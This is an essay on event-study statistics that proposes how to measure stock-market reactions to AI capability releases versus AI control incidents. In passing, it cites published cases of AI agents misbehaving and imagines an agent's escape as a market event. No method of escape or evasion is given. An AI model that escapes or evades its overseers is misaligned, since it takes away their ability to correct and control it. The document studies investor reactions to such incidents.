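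The error can also go the other way. When US regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, Biogen's shares rose, and so did shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug. Subtracting the return of an index that contained Eli Lilly would have understated Biogen's gain.

AI news can affect groups of companies at once. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. An index of legal publishers would be a poor benchmark for any one of them, because the others fell too. Brattle suggests leaving the affected companies out of the benchmark, using only the broad market as the benchmark, or looking at price changes within the day. These remedies work when the news affects a few industries, but not when it affects nearly every company.

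An error in the estimated beta can also make the benchmark wrong. If beta is off by 0.3, the abnormal return is off by 0.15 points on a day when the market moves 0.5%, but by 0.9 points when it moves 3%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu reexamined a study of companies with political connections to the incoming Treasury Secretary in 2008. The market moved more than 6% on several of the event days. The large gains in the original study disappeared when the reexamination used synthetic controls, which are mixes of other shares chosen to match the companies' earlier returns.

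They also found that the choice of model hardly matters in short windows if there are many events at random times. AI incidents don't fit that description well, because companies choose when to publish their reports and one disclosure may prompt others, as happened in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why fifty firms are not fifty observations

A researcher with only one event might try to make up for it by studying 50 AI companies. But their shares tend to move together even after subtracting the market, so the noise doesn't cancel as it would with 50 unrelated companies. Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, give the variance of the average abnormal return as

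$$\operatorname{Var}(\overline{AR})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of companies, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each one's abnormal return and $\rho$ is the average correlation between them. With 50 companies and a correlation of only 0.05, the term in brackets is 3.45, so the sample is worth about 14 independent companies. If the correlation is 0.3, it is worth about three.

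With 100 companies and a correlation of 0.05, a significance test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one more than 40% of the time. Kolari and Pynnönen cite an average correlation of 0.04 for daily returns within US industries, so 0.05 is not an extreme assumption.

Comparing companies with one another on a single day doesn't solve the problem. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) tested whether typical company characteristics were related to share returns on each trading day from 1991 to 2021. The relationship was significant at the 1% level on more than 20% of days. For characteristics such as company size, the figure could exceed 50%. On most of those days, nothing relevant to a particular study had happened, and similar companies were just reacting to the same unrelated news.

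Cohn and colleagues estimate that standard errors in such studies should be two to three times as large. Allowing for correlation within industries helped, but results were typically still significant on more than 10% of days. Doubling the standard error for the service companies in Gong's regression would cut the t-statistic from −1.95 to about −1.

A better test compares the relationship between a company characteristic and returns on the event day with the same relationship on many earlier days. If software companies often beat chipmakers by two percentage points in a day, a two-point gap after an AI incident is weak evidence that the incident caused it. This test gives roughly the right number of false alarms, although it can miss real effects. In simulations, Cohn and colleagues added half a percentage point of return for each standard deviation of a characteristic. The test detected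 this added effect more than 75% of the time for many characteristics, but only about half the time for company size.

### What happened to the losses from cyberattacks

Earlier research generally found that cyberattacks lower the victim's share price. Maréchal and colleagues found a similar average loss, but it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected the standard errors. The table shows their results for 126 incidents at 48 companies. The average cumulative abnormal return over three days was −0.84%, adjusted for the market and two other standard factors.

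| Correction | t-statistic |
|---|---|
| None | −2.58 |
| Correlation between companies | −2.10 |
| Correlation and extra volatility around the incidents | −1.23 |

The last correction made the most difference. A common test judges the losses against how much shares move on quiet days. But hacks range from trivial to disastrous, so returns vary more around incidents, and the test overstates how certain the average loss is. AI incidents probably vary at least as much.

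The correction for correlation may be too strict. Maréchal and colleagues appear to have used the formula for events that share a single date, but these incidents were spread over almost nine years, so few can have happened on the same day. Kolari and Pynnönen's formula for events on different dates sets the correlations between those dates to zero. However, the average correlation in the data was only 0.012, and the extra volatility would remain a problem even without the correction.

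The corrections didn't change the estimated loss, which remained close to 0.8%, about the same as in earlier studies. The data can't distinguish that loss from zero with much confidence, but this doesn't show that cyberattacks cost shareholders nothing.

### How small a reaction could a study detect?

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Imagine an event study with 19 control incidents on separate days, each affecting one listed company whose daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%. The standard error of the average is 2% / √19, or 0.46 percentage points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true average reaction must be at least

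$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of events. With 19 events, this is about 1.3%.

That is a large reaction compared with what theory predicts. If a catastrophe would halve a company's value, an incident that makes investors think the catastrophe is one percentage point more likely should lower the share price by only 0.5%. The study would detect a drop that small about one time in five, and would need about 125 incidents to detect it reliably.

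Even 1.3% is optimistic, because OpenAI published several of its cases together. If 19 cases came out on only six days, the smallest reliably detectable reaction would be about 2.3%.

A study of one incident at one company can detect only much larger reactions. With the same noise, the true reaction would have to be about 5.6%. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* explains that academics designed event studies for many companies or many events, but lawyers use them to examine one company's share price on one day. Much of the best work on low statistical power therefore comes from research on fraud cases.

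Low power also exaggerates the effects that researchers do find. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019), in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*, show that this happens systematically in studies of single companies. In the example with 19 incidents, suppose the true reaction is −0.5%. Only an estimated loss of at least 0.9% would be significant, and the significant estimates would average about 1.15%, more than twice the true loss. If researchers publish only those estimates, readers will greatly overestimate how much investors fear losing control of AI. Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, recommend that anyone who presents an event study also report its power.

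### Trying many windows and many tests

The choice of window can greatly change the size of the measured reaction. For companies that service old computer systems, Gong finds an average abnormal return of −0.9% over two days, −6.4% over three and −7.6% over seven. These companies did worst in every window, as Gong points out, but a researcher free to choose among the three could report either a tiny reaction or a very large one.

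Someone who tries four windows on each of five assets runs 20 tests. If the tests were independent and the news had no effect, there would be a 64% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. Overlapping windows produce similar results, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Tests on subgroups have the same problem. Maréchal and colleagues looked at 11 types of cyber incident and found significant losses only for data breaches, about 1.2% to 1.3%. These losses were significant at the 5% level in one version of the analysis and only at the 10% level in the other. Eleven independent tests at the 5% level would have a 43% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Earlier research had already pointed to the theft of confidential data, so the result is more credible than an unexpected one would be. They also report in their summary that healthcare companies lose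 5.2% on average, but that estimate has a t-statistic of only −1.59.

Shen tested four kinds of AI risk, and the misinformation result had a t-statistic of 2.23, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. Multiplying the p-value by four, the simplest correction for testing four risks, gives about 0.1. The first test would not be convincing by itself, but Shen's second test gave stronger evidence for the finding.

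A researcher can avoid most of this by choosing one main asset and one main window in advance. If several tests are necessary, they can use the kind of correction that Andrews and Farboodi applied to bond yields.

### When a study finds nothing

A result that isn't significant is often mistaken for evidence of no effect. Fisch and Gelbach (2021), in *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation*, warn that expert witnesses usually judge whether news affected a share price by testing for significance at the 95% level. If the test has low power, it can miss a real price effect and let fraud go unpunished. Researchers make the same mistake when they treat an insignificant reaction to AI incidents as proof that investors are calm.

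Suppose the study of 19 incidents finds an average reaction of −0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.1% to +0.7%. If a catastrophe would halve a company's value, a 1.1% fall could mean that each incident made investors think a catastrophe 2.2 percentage points more likely. That would be a large change in beliefs, and the study couldn't rule it out.

A precise estimate near zero would be much more informative, but it still wouldn't show that investors feel safe. They may have expected the incidents, or had one of the other theoretical reasons for not trading on their fears.

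If a study finds a significant reaction to model releases but not to incidents, that does not prove that investors care more about capabilities. There are more releases than incidents, so a smaller reaction to releases can reach significance.

### A fairer comparison of capability news and control incidents

A better study would begin by listing capability news and control incidents separately, without looking at prices. The 29 frontier releases that Borri and colleagues studied are a good start for the first list, because releases qualify based on which company made the model. The second list could include every report of a control incident from leading developers and government testers. The study would time each event by the first public statement of the relevant fact and assign news after 4 p.m. in New York to the next trading day. It would count incidents published together as one event.

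The researcher should publish these rules before collecting any prices. This helps only partly with past events, because anyone who follows the field already knows what happened on September 14, 2026. Past events are therefore best used to develop the method, which should then be tested on events that haven't happened yet.

Two or more people would then score each event for danger and capability, using only what was public at the time and without seeing prices. They would also estimate each event's direct cost to the company, so the study could compare control incidents with ordinary failures that cost about as much. Using a language model as a scorer is risky because its training data may include reports of the market reaction.

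Matching events by how much they surprise investors is harder. Investors often expect a release, while an agent's escape may come as a shock, so comparing the two directly would exaggerate how much investors care about control. Prediction markets can supply the odds for many releases, but too little money is currently bet on incidents for those odds to be reliable. A panel of forecasters could help by estimating the odds of each kind of event every month and revising its forecasts after reading the news but before seeing the prices. Counting newspaper articles would be a poor substitute, because a large price move attracts coverage.

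The main measure could be the return on a basket of AI shares relative to the broad market, over one fixed window. The study would also need the market index, yields on inflation-protected Treasuries, and prices of options that pay out after a very large fall in the index. If only the shares of the responsible company or its backers fall, investors probably expect costs for that company. If the whole index falls and the options become more expensive, it is more plausible that investors fear wider harm. The researcher should write down these interpretations before seeing the results.

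Finally, the study should state the smallest difference it could reliably detect between the average reactions to incidents and to releases. With 19 incidents, 29 releases and daily noise of 2%, that difference is about 1.7 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 0.5 points would take roughly 250 events of each kind, or about 63 of each if a basket of shares has half as much noise.

Shorter windows could help even more. If a share's daily noise of 2% is spread evenly over the six and a half hours of trading, the noise in one hour is about 0.8%, and about 39 events of each kind would be enough even without a basket. But this requires knowing each report's release time to within a few minutes, and it works only if investors can understand the news within an hour, whereas they took a week to react to DeepSeek R1.
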